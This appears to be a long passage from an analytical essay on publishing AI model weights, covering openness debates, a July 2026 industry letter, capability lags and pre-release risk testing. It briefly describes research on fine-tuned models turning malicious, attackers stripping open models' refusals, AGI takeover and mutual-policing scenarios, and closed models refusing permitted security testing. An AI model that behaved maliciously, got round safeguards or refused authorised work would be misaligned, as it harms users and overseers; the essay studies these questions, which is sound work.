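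He adds that an unusually conscientious team might lose its focus if it let in less conscientious outsiders, but most teams will believe they are unusually conscientious. Volunteers may also prefer to work on performance, because it is more fun or shows off their skill better.

The comparison with software has another weakness. A programmer can notice a mistake by reading a line of code, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, so researchers have to experiment on the model. Users of an ordinary program usually install a correction, but someone who wants to exploit a flawed model will keep the flawed copy, so open weights help people find faults more than they help people fix them.

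Some experiments do need the weights. In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight models on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, and found that the models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They compared one fine-tuned model's internal activity during malicious and harmless answers, and found a pattern that accompanied the malicious ones. When they removed the pattern, most of the bad behaviour disappeared, even in models fine-tuned on different harmful material. Ordinary access to a closed model doesn't let researchers read or change its internal activity.

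OpenAI's researchers found something similar inside GPT-4o, a closed model, but outsiders couldn't repeat the work on that model. But Turner and Soligo's group did much of its work on a model with 14 billion weights, far smaller than frontier models. So this kind of research needs some open weights, though not necessarily the newest ones, unless the largest models behave differently. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

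### Closed projects that leak or go wrong

Keeping AGI secret isn't reliably safe either. Goertzel and Pitt warn that someone could subvert a closed group's leaders, an outside power could seize the project, or a member could defect for money or power. They wouldn't take seriously any group's confidence that it was safe from these risks.

OpenAI's early history shows how a group can change course without outsiders noticing. In December 2015, Altman promised that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. A few weeks later, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an internal email that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer (reproduced in Willison, 2024). He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI didn't need to share the science, although sharing was useful for recruitment in the meantime. He had a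 serious reason, which was that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. But the public learned of the email only in 2024, when OpenAI released it during a lawsuit.

Still, the fact that a secret may leak is a weak reason to publish it. Publication makes certain what would otherwise only be possible. Counting harms alone, publishing is the safer choice only if:

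chance of theft × harm from theft > harm from publication

If the chance of theft is 20%, publishing is the less harmful choice only if a theft would do more than five times as much harm as publication. It could, because a thief who alone had an AGI might face no one able to resist. A state that seized a project would be in a similar position. But developers can reduce the chance of theft by spending on security, and a thief who wants an advantage has a reason not to share the AGI. This argument for publishing works best against people who assume that a closed AGI will stay closed.

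### Many AIs watching one another

In the 2015 interview, Steven Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. Goertzel and Pitt apply the same idea to AGIs that go wrong by themselves. If one AGI went astray in a society of AGIs with similar ethics, the others could correct it, much as Bitcoin keeps working as long as most of its participants follow the rules. This would be easier if the AGIs could inspect one another's minds. Goertzel and Pitt admit that this safeguard might fail if one AGI suddenly became far more intelligent than the rest while its values changed.

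Bostrom doubts that having many AIs would protect people even without such a leap:

- The AIs might check one another and still neglect humans. Competition among modern humans did little for the other hominid species that once shared the planet.
- Open development encourages laboratories to reuse one another's code, and any flaws along with it.
- AIs can produce a disaster together that none of them would cause alone. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, fairly simple trading programs helped send American share prices into a sudden plunge.

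Bostrom does describe a world in which the idea might work. In that world, the AIs have different goals, no coalition of them can seize control, and they compete for human customers as companies do. Even then, he thinks people would need a state strong enough to make the AIs obey the law. Without one, humans might resemble the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to attach themselves to whichever great power seemed likely to win.

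Goertzel and Pitt want AGIs to be similar enough to share ethics and understand one another, but Bostrom's worry about shared flaws is a reason to want them to be different.

Altman's answer about Dr. Evil depends on whether defenders can make as much use of AI as attackers can. In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt took some comfort from how little terrorists use the dangerous knowledge that is already public. People who can turn published science into working technology seldom join terrorist groups. Capable AI makes this less comforting because it could supply the skill these groups lack.

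Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, is calmer. He points out that the median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism is zero. AI would presumably make terrorists twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and he expects governments to ban open weights after the first small attack or a wave of expensive hacking. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack as a warning first. A ban would also stop the next release but couldn't recall the attacker's model, so his plan works only if the first model to alarm people isn't already capable of causing a catastrophe.

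Alexander is also less worried because closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which gives their owners time to see a danger coming and prepare. By Raschka's December figures, the lead was closer to three months. Either way, this protection depends on some developers keeping their best models closed.

### Whether states can stop AGI research

Some people favour openness because they think AGI is coming whatever governments do. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* records a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not".

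Goertzel and Pitt argue that a ban on AGI would not work either before or after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that human-level AGI is within reach. Before that moment, a ban has no clear target, because nobody has a test that separates early AGI from useful specialised AI, and no government will make its banks and army give up specialised AI. After it, the benefits will be so obvious that some countries will go ahead whatever the others decide, and diplomats will negotiate more slowly than researchers work. Countries can detect a nuclear test from far away, but Goertzel and Pitt think they would struggle to detect an AGI project. They also think a failed ban could be worse than none, because research would move to "rogue nations" that care less about ethics.

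Goertzel and Pitt's main prediction has held up so far. None of the leading AI powers has banned AGI research, even after a year in which company leaders announced that AGI had arrived. But governments have found more ways to intervene than Goertzel and Pitt expected. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and in June 2026 its export controls forced two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist in 2025, which would have required American companies to get a licence to use those laboratories' models. Officials didn't need to define AGI for any of these measures, because they could name the chips, companies or models they meant.

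Monitoring also looks more feasible than it did in 2012, before it was clear that frontier models would need enormous data centres. It could become less feasible if training became much cheaper.

Nobody has imposed a ban, so the claim that one would push research to less careful places is untested. Restrictions on open models might have a similar effect. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that American limits would guarantee that developers build the next generation of software on foreign models. Amodei partly accepts this reasoning in Anthropic's July statement, writing that mandatory safety tests would have to be global to be effective and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree. He thinks the Party might agree, at least on biological weapons, because it has its own reasons to fear them.

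Even if nobody can stop AGI, that alone doesn't justify publishing AGI work. Altman concluded from the same premise that someone other than Google should build AGI first. A control that can't prevent AGI might still delay it by some years, which is all that many supporters of controls want.

### Independence from suppliers and governments

Someone who has a model's weights can keep using the model if the supplier raises its prices, withdraws the version they rely on or goes out of business. A government can't easily switch it off. Anthropic's customers had no such protection in June 2026, when the US government pulled Anthropic's model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, notes that Anthropic itself argued much the same case at the time.

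Some users need this independence every day. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised cybersecurity testing among the legitimate professional uses of open models. A hospital may not want to send patients' records to an outside company's servers, and a closed model may refuse to help a security tester break into a system, even with the owner's permission. Astral Codex Ten says an AI can truly be the user's property only if its weights are open.

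The independence is only partial, because most organisations would run a large model on rented machines and depend on the developer for the next version. Anyone who wants the best open-weight model currently depends on a Chinese company. The larger difficulty is that open weights protect criminals from reasonable governments as well as hospitals from overbearing ones. A developer could instead license the weights privately to a hospital, which would no longer need the developer's servers, and someone would still be accountable for the copy. That wouldn't help people whose own government was the threat.

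### The industry letter of July 2026

Companies began lobbying with these arguments in the summer of 2026. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered action against Chinese models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), companies responded with an open letter, led by Jensen Huang of Nvidia, that urged Washington not to restrict open weights.

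Twenty-five organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, signed Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) when it appeared on 24 July. Google and OpenAI first abstained, then joined over the following weekend. PPC Land soon counted 77 signatories. Amazon also signed, although the head of its cloud business wanted "further definition" of parts of the letter, according to Capital Brief. By August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the same letter, had about 270 names.

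The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model themselves. They also expect more competition and less risk of customers being locked in to one supplier. They admit that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail unseen. They defend distillation as a common technique but accept targeted legal remedies for unlawful copying. They want the government to provide computing power for researchers and start-ups, as well as shared data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

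They never describe a model too dangerous to publish. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which makes sense for software that people can correct but less sense for model weights, because by the time a harm has been demonstrated, the released model can't be recalled.

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). On 27 July Amodei replied in Anthropic's statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He also thought that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not address the real dangers, because an authoritarian government could train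 its most dangerous model in secret and terrorists are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

He proposed three measures instead:

1. Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
2. Deter industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier.
3. Require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and exempt weaker ones.

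Critics weren't satisfied. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which Fortune (2026) explains as using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Masnick regards distillation as learning from another model's answers, and thinks it hypocritical of Anthropic to object after paying a large settlement over pirated books. Other advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could also restrict models that developers had built independently. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, finds Amodei's support for open models without "dangerous capabilities" ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

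Alexander's point is the hardest for Anthropic to answer. Mandatory testing could in effect ban the strongest open models. A tester can give a closed model credit for its developer's screening of customers and monitoring of requests, but has to assume that someone will remove an open model's refusals. The same pass mark would therefore exclude more open models than closed ones. That is reasonable if the danger is real, but it gives every company with a closed product a reason to want a strict pass mark.

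Nearly everyone in this dispute had money at stake:

| Organisation | How it makes money from AI | What unrestricted open weights do for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | Sell chips or computers | Bring more customers who run their own models |
| Microsoft, Google, Amazon | Rent out computing power; profit from closed models of their own or of companies they have invested in | Increase rentals, but create cheaper rivals to the closed models |
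| Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Develop open-weight models, in Meta's case alongside closed ones | Let them keep publishing |
| OpenAI | Mostly sells closed models | Create cheaper rivals, though it has also published open weights |
| Palantir, Box, ServiceNow, Replit | Sell software that uses AI models | Lower their costs and widen their choice |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Invest in start-ups | Make new companies cheaper to build |
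| Anthropic (did not sign) | Sells closed models | Create cheaper rivals |

Amazon's position is especially mixed because it is Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI and Google appear to have signed against their direct interest, which might be evidence of sincerity. But they signed only after people had noticed their absence, and signing didn't oblige them to publish anything. Amodei, by contrast, has an interest in a ban. He acknowledges that it would shield American AI companies from competition, but says that this was never his goal.

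On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published a separate letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to help develop tools to slow frontier development deliberately. Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Some of these people work for companies that had just defended open weights, so the companies' signatures don't show what their staff think about the pace of AI.

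### Which arguments need published weights

The argument from independence depends most on releasing weights, because published papers and inspectors' reports don't let users keep running a model after its supplier withdraws it. But an older open model or a private licence is enough for many users. Research on a model's internals also requires weights, though smaller models are enough for much of it. To find faults found only in a frontier model, outside researchers could work on it under the developer's supervision. Bostrom favours letting them contribute wherever this doesn't reveal too much other information.

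People who fear that a closed project will go wrong from within need to know its plans, its test results and who makes its decisions. Published weights would not have revealed Sutskever's email. A balance among AIs requires several capable developers, preferably with different designs, and competing closed companies can provide that at least as well as many copies of one open model. If bans are hopeless, the best thing to publish is safety techniques, so that whoever builds AGI has them.

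Concentrated power is harder to deal with. Openness about capabilities and goals would let the public see a monopoly forming, and shared ownership of AGI companies could spread the profits. Neither would do much to help citizens whose government had taken control of AGI. Published weights might help them, but only if they also had the hardware to run an AGI, and such a government could seize the data centres.

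## Estimating whether open release speeds up AGI development

Open release could affect the pace of AGI development by spreading existing abilities, pushing the frontier forward, or shortening the leader's margin over everyone else. A release can do one of these without the others. When Amazon published Ergo, companies that had never trained a model got a better one to build on, but the frontier stayed where it was because stronger models were already on sale. If a laboratory publishes a training method that all its rivals adopt, the frontier moves, but the leader may keep the same margin. People who want more time for safety research should care most about the frontier, while a developer who hopes to pause just before finishing an AGI should care most about the margin.

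### How openness affects the incentive to do research

Bostrom has little doubt that openness spreads existing AI capabilities, since software and ideas cost almost nothing to copy. He is much less sure that it speeds up new research. Researchers who can read one another's results waste less effort repeating them, and inventors don't have to deal with other companies' patents. But a company that can't keep an idea to itself makes less money from it, so it has less reason to fund new research.

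Suppose, for illustration, that AI laboratories spend $100 billion a year on research and 40% of it repeats what a rival has already done, leaving $60 billion of new work. A law that made them publish everything might cut the repetition to 10%, and the same budget would then pay for $90 billion of new work. But if lower profits led the laboratories to cut their budgets by more than a third, they would do less new work than before.

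Companies would still have some reasons to spend money on research if the results were released openly. Copying takes time, so whoever has an idea first still gets a head start. A company that does its own research is also better at using other people's. It may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that finds a new way to reach its own ore.

Bostrom thinks a rule requiring every laboratory to publish could speed up research or slow it down. He thinks a voluntary release by one laboratory would plausibly speed it up, because rivals could read its results while still profiting from their own secrets. However, in a 2003 model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul, even voluntary release can slow growth, because a philanthropist's free inventions can drive out too much commercial research.

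Bostrom's conclusion covers theory and production methods but not products that compete directly with commercial ones, such as published weights. So his reasoning supports the claim that papers speed up frontier development more than it supports the claim that weights do.

His voluntary publisher is also an altruist who gives up income, whereas most companies that publish weights expect to gain. Lambert mentions the strategy of "commoditizing" a complement, which means making whatever customers buy alongside the company's own product cheap. Free models benefit a chip maker in this way. A company that sells only its models is worse off, and Hedlin reports that some open-weight laboratories struggle to raise capital because their weights are free. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance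 and safety. That might well make open models safer, but it would also remove one of the few limits on how fast companies develop them.

Overall, Bostrom expects a little more openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AGI development. He adds that safety researchers already publish most of their work, so more openness would mainly speed up other research.

### Methods that other laboratories took up

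DeepSeek published R1 together with a paper on how it had trained the model to reason. The training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program checks each one. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to how it compares with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

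If two of eight answers are right and score 1, and six are wrong and score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO saves memory and computation because it doesn't need the second large model that the usual method at the time used to predict how good an answer would be.

Within months, Alibaba used GRPO to train its Qwen3 models, and the French company Mistral used a version of it for a reasoning model called Magistral. So published methods do spread quickly. But both companies were behind the frontier, and OpenAI already had a reasoning model, o1, so the paper mainly helped others do what OpenAI could already do. Closed laboratories may have used its methods too, but they publish too little for outsiders to tell.

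Rivals can also catch up when the leader publishes almost nothing. OpenAI kept o1's weights and training method secret, yet R1 came out 130 days after the first closed model with an equal score, by Raschka's count. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several laboratories followed o1 within months, some with several times less training computation. It also describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and from limited public information. Knowing that something is possible may be enough to make others work on it.

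Open developers also invent methods that could help the leaders. Moonshot published a design called Attention Residuals, which lets each layer of a model draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, one version matched a standard model's performance with 20% less training computation. A laboratory that adopted it would get 25% more out of the same budget (1 ÷ 0.8). Grogan puts the growth of training computation at four to five times a year, a pace that adds 25% in under two months. One such method might therefore bring the next frontier model forward by some weeks, provided the saving holds at larger sizes, and a steady stream of them would matter much more.

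Open models also give researchers something to work on. Lambert's list of open models used for research includes Meta's OPT and its training logbook (2022), Pythia, OLMo and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. He thinks openness led to much of the recent progress in AI. He may be right, and Epoch AI notes that the large laboratories still follow the academic literature. But nobody has traced how much of a frontier model comes from research on open models.

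### Price pressure on closed laboratories

Cheap open models could slow frontier development by taking revenue from the companies that fund it. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that models costing up to 50 times less are good enough for many routine tasks (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar ratio in cybersecurity tests. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

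The discount on open models shrinks near the frontier. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, cost $0.94 per task, against $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. The release still led Axios, in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), to ask how long American laboratories could go on charging top prices. But Moonshot had raised its own price for a million tokens of output from $4 for K2.6 to $15 for K3, so open developers apparently charge more when they can.

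A closed laboratory can respond to cheap open models by spending less or by hurrying to build its next model, which they can't yet match. Lambert writes in his newsletter Interconnects that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and that people like him still pay for them. If the profit comes from the best models, open models give closed laboratories a reason to speed up.

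Investors did not lose interest in closed laboratories after R1. Grogan argues that open models have destroyed these laboratories' commercial advantage, but also records Anthropic's valuation rising from $61.5 billion in March 2025, two months after R1, to $380 billion in February 2026. Grogan attributes this to circular financing, in which cloud companies invest in laboratories that then buy computing power from them, but the laboratories could still spend that money on research. The evidence rules out a collapse in investment but not a smaller effect, because valuations might have risen faster without open competitors and K3 came out after these figures end. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, which is probably true of closed models too.

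### Distillation from closed models to open ones

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, transfers ability mostly from leaders to followers, who then don't have to discover good answers by trial and error.

DeepSeek tested this by training smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs. A model with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with R1's 97.3%. A model with 1.5 billion weights scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where R1 scored 71.5%. Small models evidently learn a narrow skill much more easily than broad knowledge.

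Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil R1, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its interactions with Claude. It guesses that distillation lets a laboratory approach the broad abilities of frontier models with several times less computation. That wouldn't make up for a tenfold shortage of chips, and a laboratory also has to run its own trial-and-error training to produce a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

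People disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese open models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* attributes K3 to good work on data, algorithms and scale, and argues that distillation contributed relatively little. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* agrees that distillation doesn't account for all of China's lead in open models, but argues that it shortens the expensive last step from a strong model to a near-frontier one. Sequoia invests in AI companies and Anthropic sells a model that others distil, so neither is neutral. Outsiders can't settle the question because they can't see what data a company trained on.

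If open models depend heavily on distillation, they spread the abilities of frontier models without doing much to advance the frontier; otherwise, their developers are independent competitors.

### How far open-weight models trail

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka measures it from the first day a closed model with at least the same score was on sale to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

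The lag also depends heavily on the test. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, compared Kimi K3 with American models on two indexes. K3 was about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which gives a lot of weight to everyday programming and office work, and about five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Raschka, using a third index and counting from the day the weights came out, puts K3's lag at 95 days.

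Epoch AI's index gives a model credit according to how hard each test is. It assumes that a model's score depends on the model's ability, the test's difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The index uses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models trailed by an average of four months on this index between January and May 2026.

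Mozilla gets a similar answer from the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and the length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models:

lag = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

If the length doubled every four months, as scaling01 believes, the same difference in ability would mean a lag of only 3.2 months. Mozilla also found the length doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. scaling01 found no sign on Epoch AI's index that Chinese models would ever catch up.

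Evaluators measure hacking ability separately because it bears directly on misuse. AISI tested GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in July 2026, on 70 short tasks and found it about four months behind closed models. In one of AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such simulations, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a note Epoch AI published in October, reaches that figure by comparing GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an index of cybersecurity tests.

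| Measured by | Date in 2026 | What the test covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | Broad index, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Raschka | December | Broad index, best American open-weight model | 6 months |
| Barry | October | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | July | Short hacking tasks and long simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
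| Epoch AI | May | Broad index weighted by difficulty | 4 months |

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary partly because they use different models and dates, and partly because the lag differs by skill. An open model can catch up in programming while remaining behind in mathematics or hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

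Published tests probably understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and its questions can end up in the training data. Scores also don't measure how much computation a model needs to reach an answer, which matters to anyone who wants to run thousands of copies. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

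An average can also hide the ability that matters most. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own from start to finish. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found strong abilities of the same kind in an open-weight model about five months later (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer.

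### What the lag means for a six-month pause

Whether open-weight models would catch up during Bostrom's six-month pause for safety work depends on how far they still have to go and how fast they are moving:

months to catch up = lead ÷ speed + added delay

The lead is the number of months open developers would need, at their ordinary pace, to make the progress they still have to make. Speed is their pace during the pause divided by their ordinary pace. The added delay is any extra time they wait before publishing weights.

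With a three-month lead and no change of pace, an equally good open-weight model appears halfway through the pause. With a seven-month lead, the developer finishes the safety work a month before such a model appears. So whether the pause succeeds can depend on whether the lead matches Raschka's figure or the upper end of AISI's.

| Situation | Months until an equal open-weight model appears | Result for a six-month pause |
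|---|---|---|
| Three-month lead | 3 | Overtaken halfway through |
| Seven-month lead | 7 | One month to spare |
| Three-month lead, open developers publish two months later than now | 5 | Overtaken a month before the end |
| Three-month lead, then the frontier moves at double speed for four months before the pause | 7 | One month to spare |
| Seven-month lead, open developers move at double speed during the pause | 3.5 | Overtaken after three and a half months |
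| Three-month lead, open developers move at half speed during the pause | 6 | Just long enough |
| Open developers stop when the leader stops | Never | The lead lasts |

Later publication helps less than the table suggests, because the delay only keeps the open model from people other than its developer. The developer still has it after three months and can use it to build the next one.

The case of the faster frontier shows why the usual lag figures can mislead. In those four months, the leader makes eight months of ordinary progress and the open developers make four, so the gap grows from three months of ordinary progress to seven. But the leader had the open developers' present ability only three and a half months ago, and Raschka and AISI both measure lag by looking back in this way. For a pause, the relevant lag is the time followers will need to reach the leader's present level. In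 July, scaling01 forecast that Moonshot would need nearly nine months, counted from April, to match Mythos Preview, though such forecasts depend on trends continuing.

The lag limits a pause only if open developers can go on improving while the leader waits. If they rely on distilling the leader's models, they will slow down once they have learned what those models can teach. A leader that stops research but keeps selling its current model still provides a teacher up to that level. One that pauses with an unreleased model doesn't, and it also has a longer lead than public comparisons show. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, according to scaling01. (Open developers may have unreleased models as well.)

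Closed rivals may matter more than open release. If another closed laboratory is a month behind the pausing developer and keeps going, it will overtake that developer long before an open-weight model does.

### Weights, papers, people and chips

The lag shows how close open models are, but not how close they would be if nobody had published anything. DeepSeek released R1's weights, its paper and several distilled models at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Researchers were also moving between companies and talking to one another, and Epoch AI points out that people and ideas travel both ways between rich and poor laboratories. Rivals matched o1 quickly, which suggests that followers would have stayed fairly close even without open releases. They might have been some months further behind, but nobody has a good estimate.

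Access to chips also complicates the comparison. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that only about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China. Chinese laboratories may have stayed close because open research makes up for a shortage of chips, or because they rented or smuggled enough of them. In April, Epoch AI guessed that the gap in ability had stayed roughly constant because the gap in computing power had. But computing power can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon has far more of it than Moonshot and could read the same papers and download the same weights, yet Amazon's Ergo was still about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

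The causes of progress at the frontier are also hard to identify. Bogaart and colleagues note that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, after a year in which open-weight models also improved quickly. Frontier and open-weight models may have sped up each other's progress, or both may have gained from more chips and better research tools. Governments could learn more by asking developers to record which published weights and methods went into each new model, and which other models' outputs they trained it on. Closed laboratories would have to answer too, because only they know how much open work contributed to frontier models.

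## Testing a model before its weights are published

A developer has to determine whether a model is safe to publish before releasing its weights. Nobody can monitor or withdraw the weights afterward, so nearly all of the safety work has to be done before release.

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a procedure for testing a model before its weights are released. They started with a general framework for managing AI risks, which assumed that the developer keeps control of the model, and adapted its six stages for developers who are about to give up that control.

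| Stage | What the developer does | What changes for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Lists the harms the model could do and who might cause them | Nobody can watch how people use the model later |
| Set thresholds | Decides how much danger is too much | Limits have to be stricter, because the developer can't fall back on controlling access |
| Analyse | Tests the model and keeps watching after release | Tests have to cover versions that other people could make |
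| Evaluate | Places the model in a green, yellow or red zone | Only safeguards that survive further training count |
| Mitigate | Reduces the danger and tests again | Most of the work has to happen before or during training |
| Govern | Makes particular people responsible | Companies that host or adapt the model need procedures of their own |

Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes the weights of near-frontier models. Its staff know the practical problems, but they also have a reason to prefer rules that allow release.

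### Who might misuse the model

A model that could help someone make a virus or break into a network is dangerous only if people with bad intentions can get that help from it. Tse and colleagues divide these people into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can retrain a model thoroughly, and actors whose money, data and computing power match the developer's. The groups can help one another. For example, a professional team that removes a model's safeguards can post the altered copy for ordinary users.

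Developers tend to be vague about the attackers they have in mind. James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* compares the safety policies that twelve frontier developers had published by April 2026. The start-up Magic described a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and some, including Nvidia and Cohere, described no attacker at all. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish their weights, had disclosed very little on the subject.

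Zhang wants testers to describe the attacker before they begin, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field (virology, say), organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each of them can change the result of a test. If a model manages a certain break-in on 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try five times has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵), while one who can try a hundred times has an 87% chance. A gang looking for flaws in its own copy of a program could make a hundred attempts, but someone attacking a bank's live network would probably set off an alarm long before that. The same model could therefore look safe or dangerous depending on the attacker, so nobody can interpret its score without knowing which attacker the testers meant.

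### Choosing the comparison

Most developers who assess open weights now rely on an idea from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools, such as web search. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating it:

1. Name the threat and the people who might carry it out.
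2. Estimate how much danger exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the danger in spite of those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" rates the marginal risk of the open models of 2024 as low for finding flaws in software, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. It rates the marginal risk as considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, many such models ran on a phone or laptop, and good defences were hard to find. The paper also reviews seven earlier studies of misuse and finds that six left part of the analysis incomplete.

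A year later the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness. But people who agree on that can still choose different baselines. Two studies that Kapoor and colleagues cited in 2024 had found that language models gave no significant advantage over the internet. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading language models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who had only internet search. A model as good as those in the trial therefore adds a lot, at least to what a novice knows, if the baseline is a search engine, but almost nothing if the baseline is an equally good model that anyone can already download.

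Comparing each new model with the best existing open one has a serious flaw, because every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose novices using the best open model succeed at some dangerous task 5% of the time, and developers agree to publish a model only if it adds no more than two percentage points. After n releases that each add the full amount:

success rate = 5% + n × 2 points

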